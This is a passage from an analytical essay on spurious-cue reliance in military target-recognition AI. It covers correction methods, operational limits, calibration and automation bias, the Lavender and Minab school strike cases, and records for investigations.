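Developers can also make better use of the few unusual pictures they already have. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) sorts the training pictures into groups by label and cue, such as "tank on sand" and "tank on paving". Ordinary training minimises the average error over all pictures, whereas group DRO minimises the average error in the worst group:

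choose θ to minimise: max over groups g of [ (1/n_g) × Σ error(θ, picture) ]

θ stands for the network's parameters, n_g is the number of pictures in group g, and the sum runs over those pictures. Suppose rare combinations make up 5% of the pictures. A rule based on the background has an error of 0.05 on common combinations and 0.9 on rare ones, while a rule based on the vehicle has an error of 0.2 on both. Ordinary training produces the background rule because its average error is lower, at about 0.09 compared with 0.2. Group DRO produces the vehicle rule because its error on the worst group is 0.2 instead of 0.9.

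Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this on Waterbirds, a collection they made by pasting birds onto pictures of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

| Training settings | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
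|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

With standard settings, a large network gets every training picture right, including the 56 exceptions, though it may only have memorised them. The worst group's training error is then almost zero, so group DRO has little to improve. On a collection of celebrity faces, group DRO brought no gain under standard settings. A strong penalty or stopping training early prevents the network from memorising the exceptions. But the rise from 21.3% to 84.6% overstates the benefit, because a developer who did not use group DRO would not choose settings that give 21.3%. Compared with ordinary training under standard settings, the gain is about 25 percentage points.

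*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) points out that group DRO also assumes each group will look the same in use as it did in training. When the researchers changed the mix of species within a rare group of Waterbirds, most correction methods lost a good deal of accuracy on the worst group. Similarly, if an army's few pictures of tanks on paving all show one type of tank, a corrected model could be less accurate on other types.

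#### Retraining the last layer

A network may recognise the target well and still give the background too much weight in its final sum. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its accuracy on the worst group, the group of images it classified least accurately, was 38.4%, but rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. They therefore kept all the earlier layers of such networks and trained a new last layer on a small set in which every combination of bird and background was equally common. On the standard version of Waterbirds, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 74.9% to 92.9% but lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%.

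The method fails if the earlier layers never learned the target. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the task using pictures that join a handwritten digit to a car or truck. When the digit always matched the vehicle in training, a new last layer could not identify the vehicle well. When the digit and vehicle disagreed in 1% of the training pictures, a new last layer identified the vehicle almost as well as a network trained without the digits. A few exceptions in the original training data can make a later repair possible.

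*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested the method on pictures of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases had a coloured patch on the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64% to 86%, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94% to 78%. A tank detector repaired in a similar way might find more tanks but also report more trucks as tanks, so the system's users should decide whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

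Some units that the new layer still used responded to the lesion when it was alone but to the patch when one was present. This finding comes from activation maps, which Le and colleagues acknowledge may be inaccurate. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) studied the problem by changing the network's activations. In the range-marker example, the detector's score is 6.0 with the marker and 2.6 with grass in its place. Suppose a tester replaces the activations at the marker's location in one layer with those from the grass picture. If the score falls to 2.9, the replacement has removed (6.0 − 2.9) / (6.0 − 2.6) = 91% of the marker's effect. If the same replacement in a later layer gives 5.7, it has removed only 9%.

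Wang and Lu found that a cue's influence spreads to other locations as the network processes a picture, until replacing the activations at the cue's original location has little effect. They conclude that correcting the model at a fixed late layer may change its answer without removing its dependence on the cue. Their method chooses a suitable layer for each picture, but it needs a mask showing where the cue is.

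#### Penalising the wrong region

If developers can mark the cue, they can discourage the network from using it at all. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a term to the training error:

total error = classification error + λ₁ × Σ (gradient at marked points)² + λ₂ × Σ (parameters)²

The second term is a penalty that shrinks the gradients that a gradient map would show at the marked points. The method was tested on pictures of handwritten digits, each with a grey square in a corner. The square's shade depended on the digit in training but was random in the test. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in the test. With the penalty, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same level as a network trained without the squares. Marking need not take long. In a simpler task with two possible rules, marking 50 pictures, 0.2% of the total, was enough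 to switch the network to the other rule, provided that every training batch included marked pictures.

Removing the whole cue can change the answer even when the gradient is small, so testers still need to remove or swap the cue afterwards. The penalty can also do harm if a radar network uses the marked ground only to correct its measurement of the vehicle.

### When nobody knows the cue

Group DRO requires someone to name the cue and label it in every training picture. Several newer methods look for the exceptions automatically. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) finds them by changing the input slightly. A trained network handles common pictures with a shared rule but fits the exceptions one by one, so small changes flip its answers on the exceptions much more often. Rebalancing the data with the exceptions found this way raised accuracy on the worst-performing group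 of Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) looks for samples that lie scattered in the network's internal representation, and reports improvements of more than 20% over ordinary training on image and language tests.

These gains are large, but results under harder conditions are less encouraging. Delzer and Bender compared correction methods using scarce data and a validation set that contained the same misleading cue. Developers use the validation set to choose between versions of a model, but this one had too few exceptions to the cue to make that choice reliable. The most consistent method added counterfactual pictures to the training data. Many of the others depended on group labels, which are often impractical to collect by hand. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) notes that even methods that train without group labels often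 need them in validation to specify which bias to correct.

Automatic data selection can even reinforce a model's reliance on misleading cues. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) found that widely used scores for selecting informative training examples depend largely on such cues. A contractor who trims a dataset with one of these scores may discard the images that would have corrected the detector's reliance on them.

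No method can identify the right cue without exceptions in the data or outside knowledge. If every tank stands in sunshine and every empty wood is under cloud, nothing in the pictures or labels shows that the army cares about tanks rather than sunshine. Ross and colleagues bring in an expert's knowledge by training a series of networks, penalising each for relying on the parts of the input that mattered most to the earlier ones, and having the expert choose between the resulting rules. On the digits with grey squares, the second network no longer relied on the squares.

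### Other cues and fresh tests

Removing one shortcut can make a network rely more on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, demonstrated this with UrbanCars, the collection that Sarridis and colleagues later used. In its training pictures, the background and the nearby object each match the type of vehicle 95% of the time. The table shows how many points accuracy fell when one or both cues were misleading:

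| Training | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, labels for both cues | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

With only background labels, group DRO trains the model to make fewer errors on vehicles in front of unusual backgrounds. The object still matches the vehicle in 95% of those pictures, so the model can easily do this by relying more on the object. A tester who checked only for reliance on the background would have reported success. Labelling both cues reduced reliance on both, but accuracy under the training conditions fell from about 98% to 92%. Li, Evtimov and colleagues did better with a separate last layer for each kind of cue, which kept the three drops in accuracy to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. Their method doesn't need a label for each picture, but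 developers must know what kinds of cue to expect.

A corrected model needs to be tested on new data in which several associations do not hold, including ones the developers did not try to correct. Reusing the pictures that guided the correction inflates the score. Suppose developers test 20 versions on the same 100 counterexamples, and each version would get 80% right in the long run. The best version will typically score about 87% by chance, but it will score about 80% on new pictures.

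### Corrections on radar images

When Li and colleagues adjusted the brightness of the clutter in MSTAR, they gave each image a random ratio of target to clutter brightness within a narrow range, such as 11 to 14 decibels:

ratio = 20 × log₁₀(average target brightness / average clutter brightness)

To lower an image's signal-to-clutter ratio from 18 decibels to a randomly drawn 12, the software multiplies the clutter by 10^((18 − 12)/20), or about 2. This reduced reliance on clutter, but large networks can still use the clutter's texture because multiplying every point by the same number preserves it.

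Starting from parameters trained on ordinary photographs reduced ConvNeXtTiny's reliance on clutter and raised its test accuracy from 55% to 98%. It still relied on clutter more than any other network in the comparison.

Dong and colleagues instead added a second network that assigns a weight to each feature the recogniser extracts. They intended it to strengthen features of the target and weaken those of the background:

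total error = ordinary classification error + λ × classification error with the weighted features

They call this a causal regulariser. On MSTAR, it raised the accuracy of VGG16, a standard network, from 92.8% to 98.6%, and that of A-ConvNet, a network designed for radar images, from 98.4% to 99.2%. On images taken with the radar pointed down more steeply than in training, it raised VGG16's accuracy from 96.4% to 98.4%.

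These gains do not show that the networks relied less on the ground. Neither part of the formula indicates which features belong to the target. If the ground predicts the vehicle type, as it does in MSTAR, giving the ground more weight can reduce both errors. Dong and colleagues did not test the networks on changed backgrounds, which would have shown whether the gains came from better use of the vehicle or of the ground.

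### Models simple enough to read

Some researchers would avoid the problem by not using opaque models. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models, which people can understand, rather than opaque models with explanations added afterwards. She disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate, especially when the data consist of meaningful measurements.

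Much military data is of this kind, including maintenance records, supply requests and the speed and course of ships. A readable model might give a gearbox three points for metal particles in the oil, two for high temperature and one for long service, and flag it for inspection at four points. If the model also gave two points for being at a particular base, a mechanic could ask whether that base simply reports faults more carefully. Similarly, if a model gave weight to prepaid phone cards, which SIPRI's researchers identified as a risky proxy for enemy fighters, a lawyer could see this and object.

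Readers still need to know how the data were produced. Ross and colleagues describe a medical model that learned that asthma lowered the risk for patients with pneumonia. Patients with asthma did have a lower risk in the data, because hospitals gave them better care. If hospitals had used the model to decide who needed care, they could have withdrawn the treatment that lowered the risk. A maintenance model could make the same mistake about a part that rarely fails because mechanics inspect it every week.

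Images are much harder to handle with a readable model. A weighted sum of an image's pixel values is easy to read, but if a tank in the image moves slightly to the left, each weight applies to a different part of the tank. Such a model would lose a lot of accuracy wherever the target's position, angle and surroundings vary.

As a compromise, a network could measure a vehicle's length and width and count its wheels, and a short rule could then identify the vehicle from these measurements. An analyst could check each measurement against the image, but the network would remain opaque and could still base its estimate of length on the ground around the vehicle. Rudin also favours image networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training examples. A match between two turrets is easier to question than a bare score, but, like an explanation map, it doesn't show which property of the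 turret mattered. Readable models are therefore a sensible first choice for records, but not yet a general replacement for networks that recognise vehicles in images.

### Limits on use

If no correction works well enough, an armed force can use the system only in conditions where tests have shown that it performs adequately. The limits should be based on things operators can check without the network, such as the terrain on a map, the sensor's angle and the vehicle types in the training data. The network's own confidence is unsuitable because it can stay high when a shortcut fails.

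Shaya's measurements of radar viewing angle show how to set such a limit. Each network had 230 images per vehicle type for training and validation, however many angles the images came from. The averages of 57%, 39% and 26% at gaps of 15°, 30° and 45° conceal large differences, which appear in the results for networks trained at a single angle:

| Training angle | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
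|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 88.0% | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| 30° | 58.5% | 87.8% | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | 89.2% | 41.6% |
| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | 82.8% |

The figures for matching angles come from the validation images that Shaya used to choose the best stage of training, so they may be slightly too high. If a force requires 80% accuracy, only the training angles qualify. An average would be a poor basis for the limit, since accuracy at a gap of 15° is 71.9% in one case and 41.6% in another.

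Shaya had no images at gaps smaller than 15°. A straight line between the average accuracies at 0° and 15° would cross 80% at a gap of about 3.6°, but accuracy need not fall in a straight line, so the force would have to test a tolerance of, say, 3° before allowing it. A crew can follow such a limit as a horizontal distance. For a radar aircraft flying at 6 kilometres over flat ground, permitted angles of 27° to 33° mean the target must be between 9.2 and 11.8 kilometres away.

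Training on more angles did not widen the limit when the number of images stayed fixed. A network trained at 30° scored 71.0% at 45°, while one trained at both 15° and 30° scored 63.9%, because it had fewer images from 30°, the more useful angle. Shaya did not test whether a larger collection would change this. A force with limited flying time should therefore concentrate on collecting images at the angles it expects to use.

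The limit must also account for vehicle types that the system does not name. When Shaya's networks had no training images of ten types at 60°, they assigned 89.5% of the test images of those types at that angle to one of the other 30. If all 40 types were equally common, at least 23% of the reports naming one of the 30 would be of vehicles from the other ten. Checking the angle only for the reported type would miss these mistakes. Shaya recommends calculating the gap for every candidate type and passing the image to an analyst when the gap is large.

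With these figures, a rule for stopping could be:

- Pass the image to an analyst if the terrain or sensor setting is unknown or not on the permitted list.
- Do the same if any vehicle type that might be present has no training images within 3° of the current angle.
- Suspend the system after any change to the model or sensor until testers have repeated the tests.
- Suspend it if analysts find 13 or more mistakes in a random sample of 50 outputs.

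If the system is still 85% accurate, the last condition will suspend it by mistake about 3% of the time. If accuracy has dropped to 57%, the condition will suspend it more than 99% of the time. But analysts can't apply the condition until they know what the vehicles really were, and in combat they may find out late or never. The checks on terrain, angle and vehicle type therefore have to come first.

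Limiting a model's use does not remove a shortcut it has learned, so an opponent may still exploit the shortcut under the permitted conditions. An opponent who learns that the system is not allowed over woodland can also move vehicles into the woods. The force then needs another sensor, or enough analysts to examine the images of woodland.

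## What operators need to know when they decide

Limits on terrain, sensor angle and vehicle type work only if the operator can compare them with current conditions before acting. The operator may have an hour or less than a minute, and either is too short to swap image backgrounds or study training data. Testers therefore have to present their findings in a form that operators can use quickly.

### What an operator can use in the time available

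Five facts are short enough to read on a screen and can change what an operator does next:

| What the operator needs to know | Example of a useful answer | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Where testers tried the system | Desert and farmland, with the radar pointed 27° to 33° below the horizontal | Compare this with the map and the sensor setting |
| How far present conditions differ | Woodland, at 45° | Ignore the label and pass the image to an analyst |
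| Which data the output came from | One satellite image and one database entry | Look for a source that does not repeat either of them |
| How old the data are | The image dates from 2019 | Ask for a new image |
| What the system does not check | It does not compare the entry with newer images or public maps | Make that comparison by hand |

The age of the data should mean the time since the last observation. If an officer re-approved a database entry last month without looking at a new image, the screen may show last month's date, but the information is as old as the last image.

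The last row is the hardest to fill in, because a screen normally shows what a system did, not what it left out. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives an example from tests in which AI drew up possible courses of action. Some of its plans matched an infrared weapon to a target without allowing for cloud. An operator who knew that the software ignored the weather could have caught the mistake by checking a forecast.

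Operators also need to know how well people do the same job without the system. The National Academies, in a report on testing AI for the US Air Force, expect users to judge a system against performance before AI. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Military Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably changed since, but an operator looking at a hazy image would still need to know its accuracy in poor visibility, not the average.

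These figures concern Maven's automatic target recognition. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, this is only one of many data feeds into the Maven Smart System. A user of the platform could not tell from a high recognition score whether a database entry about a building was still correct.

### Confidence and calibration

Many systems show a confidence figure beside each answer. In a well-calibrated system, these figures match how often the system is right, so about 90 of every 100 answers given 90% confidence are correct.

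A US Air Force experiment shows that an AI program's confidence can far exceed its accuracy. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* first reported remarks on the experiment by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. Developers first gave an experimental target recognition program data on one surface-to-surface missile, from a sensor with a slanting view. The program then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said it was right about 25% of the time but had a confidence of about 90%.

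An operator who saw 100 of these detections would expect 10 to be wrong, but 75 would be. A commander who relied on the stated confidence might send ten aircraft to ten sites and expect to find missiles at nine. On average, the crews would find them at two or three.

A network's confidence can stay high when a shortcut fails, as in the tank and truck example. The Air Force program may have relied on a shortcut, or it may never have learned what missiles look like from above. Simpson blamed the training data, and the published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

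Simpson's figures do not show how well current systems are calibrated. The test is at least five years old, since Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) listed the Defense One report on it in December 2021. The program was experimental, and Simpson gave rounded figures without a sample size. Military Times repeated them in 2026 as accuracy "in real conditions", although the Defense One report describes a test with a change of sensor.

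A detector can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated in one place. Suppose it reports 90 vehicles, each with 90% confidence. In the desert, 76 of 80 reports are right, and in a forest, 5 of 10 are. In total, 81 of 90 are right, which matches the 90% confidence, but an operator in the forest should expect half the reports to be wrong.

A unit that can find out whether a few detections were correct can check a system's calibration for itself. The chance that five or more of ten independent detections are wrong is about 0.2% if the system is right 90% of the time, and about 98% if it is right 25% of the time. Ten detections in the new conditions would therefore usually have been enough to expose a gap as large as the one Simpson described, provided they came from different sites and somebody could confirm what was there.

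### Accepting wrong advice

An operator with good information may still not use it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. This bias leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that the machine does not flag.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that was usually right. All the students could see the gauges, which were always right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time. Later work found both kinds of mistake among airline pilots, so professional training does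 not remove them.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied a task closer to military work. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then showed them advice attributed to a human or an AI system and let them change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Results also varied with the difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be. A short course that only makes soldiers familiar with AI could therefore make them rely on it more, although the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not test a course.

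In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed people pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then asked them to remember which was which and decide whether to fire. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. Participants usually changed their minds when it disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. They were students and members of the public in a simulation, and the task was deliberately uncertain, so the size of the effect may not carry over to trained crews.

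Most studies of serving officers have been surveys. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed officers at two American war colleges for *AI and the future of warfare* (2023) and found that officers can support using AI-enabled weapons they do not trust. Their answers describe attitudes, so finding out how officers act would take an experiment in which researchers give them a wrong recommendation and a deadline, and count how many reject it.

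### When explanations help

Explanations of an AI system's advice do not always help people make better decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the tone of product reviews and answer questions from a law-school admission test, with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. The people and the system together did better than either alone, but adding explanations did not improve their results further.

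Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues found the opposite in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Their participants had to find the exit of a maze, and an AI system suggested an answer that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made little difference in easy mazes. In hard ones, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easy to check. Explanations that took a lot of effort to check helped less. Participants also relied less on wrong advice when the reward for correct answers was larger. DARPA's programme had likewise found that explanations improved performance only on sufficiently hard tasks.

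According to the best account, explanations help when they let a person check the answer with less work than solving the problem alone. For example, a person can follow a suggested path through a maze and see whether it runs into a wall. Highlighted words in a review show what may have influenced the system, but the reader still has to judge the review. Similarly, a highlighted patch on the roof of a building makes a target recommendation look well founded without giving the analyst anything to verify. If the explanation instead reads "Naval facility, according to an entry based on an image from 2019", the analyst can look up the entry.

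The timing of an AI system's suggestion matters too. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people think first, such as asking for a decision before showing the system's suggestion. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than with explanations alone, but liked the designs less. An armed force that chooses software by asking operators which version they prefer could therefore reject the version that leads to fewer mistakes.

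### Short checks on Lavender's output

The best-known claims about automation bias in war concern Lavender, the Israeli system that scores people as suspected militants. *'Lavender'* (2024), Yuval Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects, and that the army approved wide use of its output after a check of several hundred cases found it about 90% accurate. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

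The Israeli military disputed this account, saying it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether somebody was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces may attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because neither the system's records nor the analysts' reviews are public.

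If the officers' account is accurate, the short check could have removed very few errors. Suppose 10 of 100 people on a list are there by mistake, and 9 of those 10 are men. Checking that each person is male removes one mistake and leaves 9 among 99, so the error rate falls from 10% to 9.1%. The check would catch a phone that a man had passed to a woman in his family, but not one he had passed to his brother.

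Lack of staff does not fully explain a 20-second check. Checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Ten minutes each would take about 6,170 hours, which 40 analysts working ten-hour days could complete in just over two weeks. But more time helps only if analysts can see which calls, contacts or addresses raised a score and can compare them with evidence from other sources.

### The school in Minab

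On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports 156 dead, including 120 children, while some other reports put the number of children killed at 123.

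The school stood on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, according to Just Security. It had once been part of the compound. Satellite images taken years before the strike showed walls between the school and the base, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. The US target database still listed the site as a military facility.

An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times. That database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry, which was based on images that were seven years old. In a letter,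 the Office of Senator Tim Kaine complains that officials kept revalidating the school as a military target despite the analyst's concerns.

Officials had at least one more chance to catch the error. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises a CNN report in which three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". It is unclear whether anyone used target vetting, an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, for the school.

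#### What the reports say about AI

Early reporting blamed people. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary military finding that the United States was responsible for the strike and that outdated target data might have caused it. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officers and people familiar with the campaign. They said the compound was probably a deliberate target that analysts had chosen in advance and kept on a list compiled over decades. In their account, the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, and analysts made the mistake by missing changes in the images and public information about the school, including business listings.

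In September, several outlets reported that an internal Pentagon review also blamed reliance on AI. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) lists outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system, and says US personnel knew within hours that they had hit a school. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) traces the account to a Bloomberg investigation whose sources were officials familiar with the review, so these articles do not independently confirm one another. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site and that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated data.

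Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This may be true even if Bloomberg's account is correct. Software that retrieves and ranks database entries can work as designed and still recommend a school that the database lists as a naval facility. The early and later reports may also be compatible, because people could have put the site on the list years earlier and Maven could have selected it from that list in February.

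The Pentagon had still not published the findings of its investigation by 26 November, O'Connor reported. The investigation began in March, and members of Congress demanded the results in July, according to Stewart and Ali (2026) in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). This is his opinion, and it does not establish what the person knew about the recommendation.

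#### Ignorance of what the system checks

No public evidence shows that a learned shortcut caused the strike on the school, for example by leading a network to mistake a playground for a parade ground. The known failures are an old entry, a note that did not reach it, and warnings that people reportedly ignored. If the expectation about Maven was reported accurately, some staff also did not know what the system checked.

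Like a shortcut, this kind of ignorance can stay hidden for a long time. Most entries for permanent bases stay correct for years, so software that repeats them will usually be right whether or not it checks their age. Users who see its good record have no reason to ask whether it does. As in the 1999 flight simulation, people who believe a machine checks for a problem may stop checking for it themselves.

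Repeated reviews are also less reliable than they seem if they use the same data. Suppose each of three reviewers catches 80% of outdated entries. If their checks are independent, all three miss only 8 of 1,000 outdated entries (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If they all look at the same old image and miss the same changes, they miss 200. Adding one reviewer with a new image would therefore help more than adding two who use the old one.

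A tester can find out in advance whether a system takes the age of data into account by copying a target's file, changing only the date of the latest image from 2026 to 2019, and comparing the recommendations. If the score stays the same and no warning appears, operators need to know that they must check dates themselves. In a second test, the tester enters a note that the building is now a school, once in the target file and once in a separate intelligence tool. If the recommendation changes only when the note is in the target file, the system is not connected to the intelligence tool.

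AI could also help prevent such mistakes. The Decoder mentions a proposal to automatically check targets against public services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person. But Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features. He also warned that AI that merely copies existing tasks can repeat unchallenged assumptions faster.

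### Records for an investigation

Investigators may not even be able to establish whether AI was used in a strike. An official had said that 85 strikes used AI for targeting. When Airwars later asked US Central Command about a strike that killed a civilian, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, the command replied that it had "no way of knowing" whether that strike was one of the 85.

A record of who pressed the approval button would not be enough to reconstruct the reasons for a recommendation. An investigator would need:

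| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| The exact images, messages and database entries, with the dates of observation | What information did the system have, and how old was it? |
| The model's version, parameters and settings | Can the investigator run the same system again? |
| For a language model, the full instructions, the documents it retrieved and any written reasoning | How did the request or a document affect the answer? |
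| The scores, and the alternatives that ranked lower | How close was another recommendation? |
| A copy of what the operator saw, including warnings | Did the operator have a fair chance to notice the problem? |
| The times of each step, and any changes or dismissed warnings | How long did the review take, and who overrode what? |
| What people later found at the site | Was the recommendation correct? |

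With these records, an investigator can rerun the system, changing one input at a time. In a case like Minab, the investigator would replace the old entry with a correct one. If the site disappears from the recommendations, the old entry caused it to be recommended. If it stays, the investigator would look for another cause, such as an image that still showed the old compound. A language model may give different answers to the same input, so the investigator would run each version perhaps 100 times and compare how often the site appears.

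An investigator needs to test the version of the model that operators used when they made the decision. If a contractor has since retrained the model and kept no copy, the investigator can test only its replacement, which may rely on different cues. Each system that contributed to the recommendation also needs to save its output, because a recommendation may combine results from an image recogniser, a database search and a language model. A record of only the last step would show that a site ranked first, but not which of the three systems caused that ranking.

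Secrecy and contracts are harder problems than storage, since some of the inputs will be classified and the supplier may regard the model's parameters as its property. Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle because the inputs for 1,000 recommendations, at 200 megabytes each, would take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

Armed forces should keep records of successful strikes as well. If investigators examine only disasters, they will miss the recommendations that were right because an outdated entry happened to still be true. A random sample of 50 correct recommendations, with a new image for each site, would show how often the system had relied on data that nobody had checked. Operators would also learn how old the data for their area is before their next decision.

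## Deciding whether to accept a system nobody can fully explain

After the tests, corrections and limits on use, an official must still accept the system or send it back, usually without fully knowing why it gives its answers. Some people think a good test record is enough to justify acceptance. Others also want to know what the answers depend on. They argue that a record covers only the tested conditions, that an enemy will change them, and that commanders must be able to justify an attack.

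### The case for tested reliability

The best-known argument for relying on tests comes from medicine, where a clinical trial can show that a drug helps even when nobody can say why. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Lithium has stabilised patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

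London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. An engineer can explain each choice in a bridge's design because engineers know the forces and materials well. Medical knowledge is far less complete, and medical explanations have often been wrong. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they believed this would stop the disease coming back. Clinical trials later showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. The researchers stopped it early because these people were developing lung cancer and dying more often than the comparison group. London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless they bring patients some other clear benefit.

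Some military writers, including the US Army project officer Thom Hawkins, have similar doubts about explanations. Armed forces already rely on things they cannot explain. A handler can't say which molecules a detection dog responds to, but a unit can hide explosives in known places and count how many the dog finds. A careful unit will choose a handler who doesn't know where the explosives are, in case the dog is reacting to the handler. The unit can then check which cue the dog uses without understanding how smell works.

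Human judgement is opaque too. London describes doctors' judgement as resting on associations their colleagues often cannot inspect. Software is easier to test, because a tester can run the same 10,000 images through it as often as necessary, while a human analyst would get tired and remember some of them.

But copies of a network share their mistakes, which people usually don't. Suppose 100 drones search a wood, and each has a 5% chance of misidentifying what it sees. If their mistakes were independent, the chance that 20 or more were wrong at once would be less than one in a million. If all 100 use the same network and the shortcut it relies on fails in that wood, they may all be wrong together. A commander can also question an officer about a judgement and hold the officer responsible for it.

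In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend interpretability against the charge that prioritising it over accuracy is a "lethal prejudice". They argue that the benefits of medical AI depend on how doctors and patients interpret its output, so the most accurate system may not be the one that helps patients most.

The simpler model may also be more accurate overall. Suppose a readable recogniser is right 88% of the time in all conditions. An opaque one is right 95% of the time in the conditions where it was tested, but only 50% of the time where its shortcut fails. If the shortcut fails in a share q of its uses, its overall accuracy is 95 − 45q per cent, which drops below 88% once q exceeds about 16%. An army that expects to exceed that share should choose the readable model, if all mistakes are equally serious. London's warning applies to an army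 that fights in the conditions where it tested.

### When a test result carries over to a new place

London acknowledges that patients often differ from the people in a trial, so doctors have to judge how age or another illness will change a drug's effect. Even partial knowledge of the drug helps. A doctor who knows that the kidneys clear a painkiller from the body will be careful about giving it to a patient whose kidneys are failing, even without knowing exactly how it relieves pain.

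The main cue plays the same part for a target recogniser. Suppose a recogniser scores 95% in the desert, and an army wants to use it in a forest where it has no labelled images. If the recogniser relies on the vehicle, it will be right 90% of the time in the forest. If it relies on the background, it will be right 50% of the time. Before any further tests, the two possibilities seem equally likely:

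expected accuracy in the forest = P(vehicle) × 90% + P × 50%

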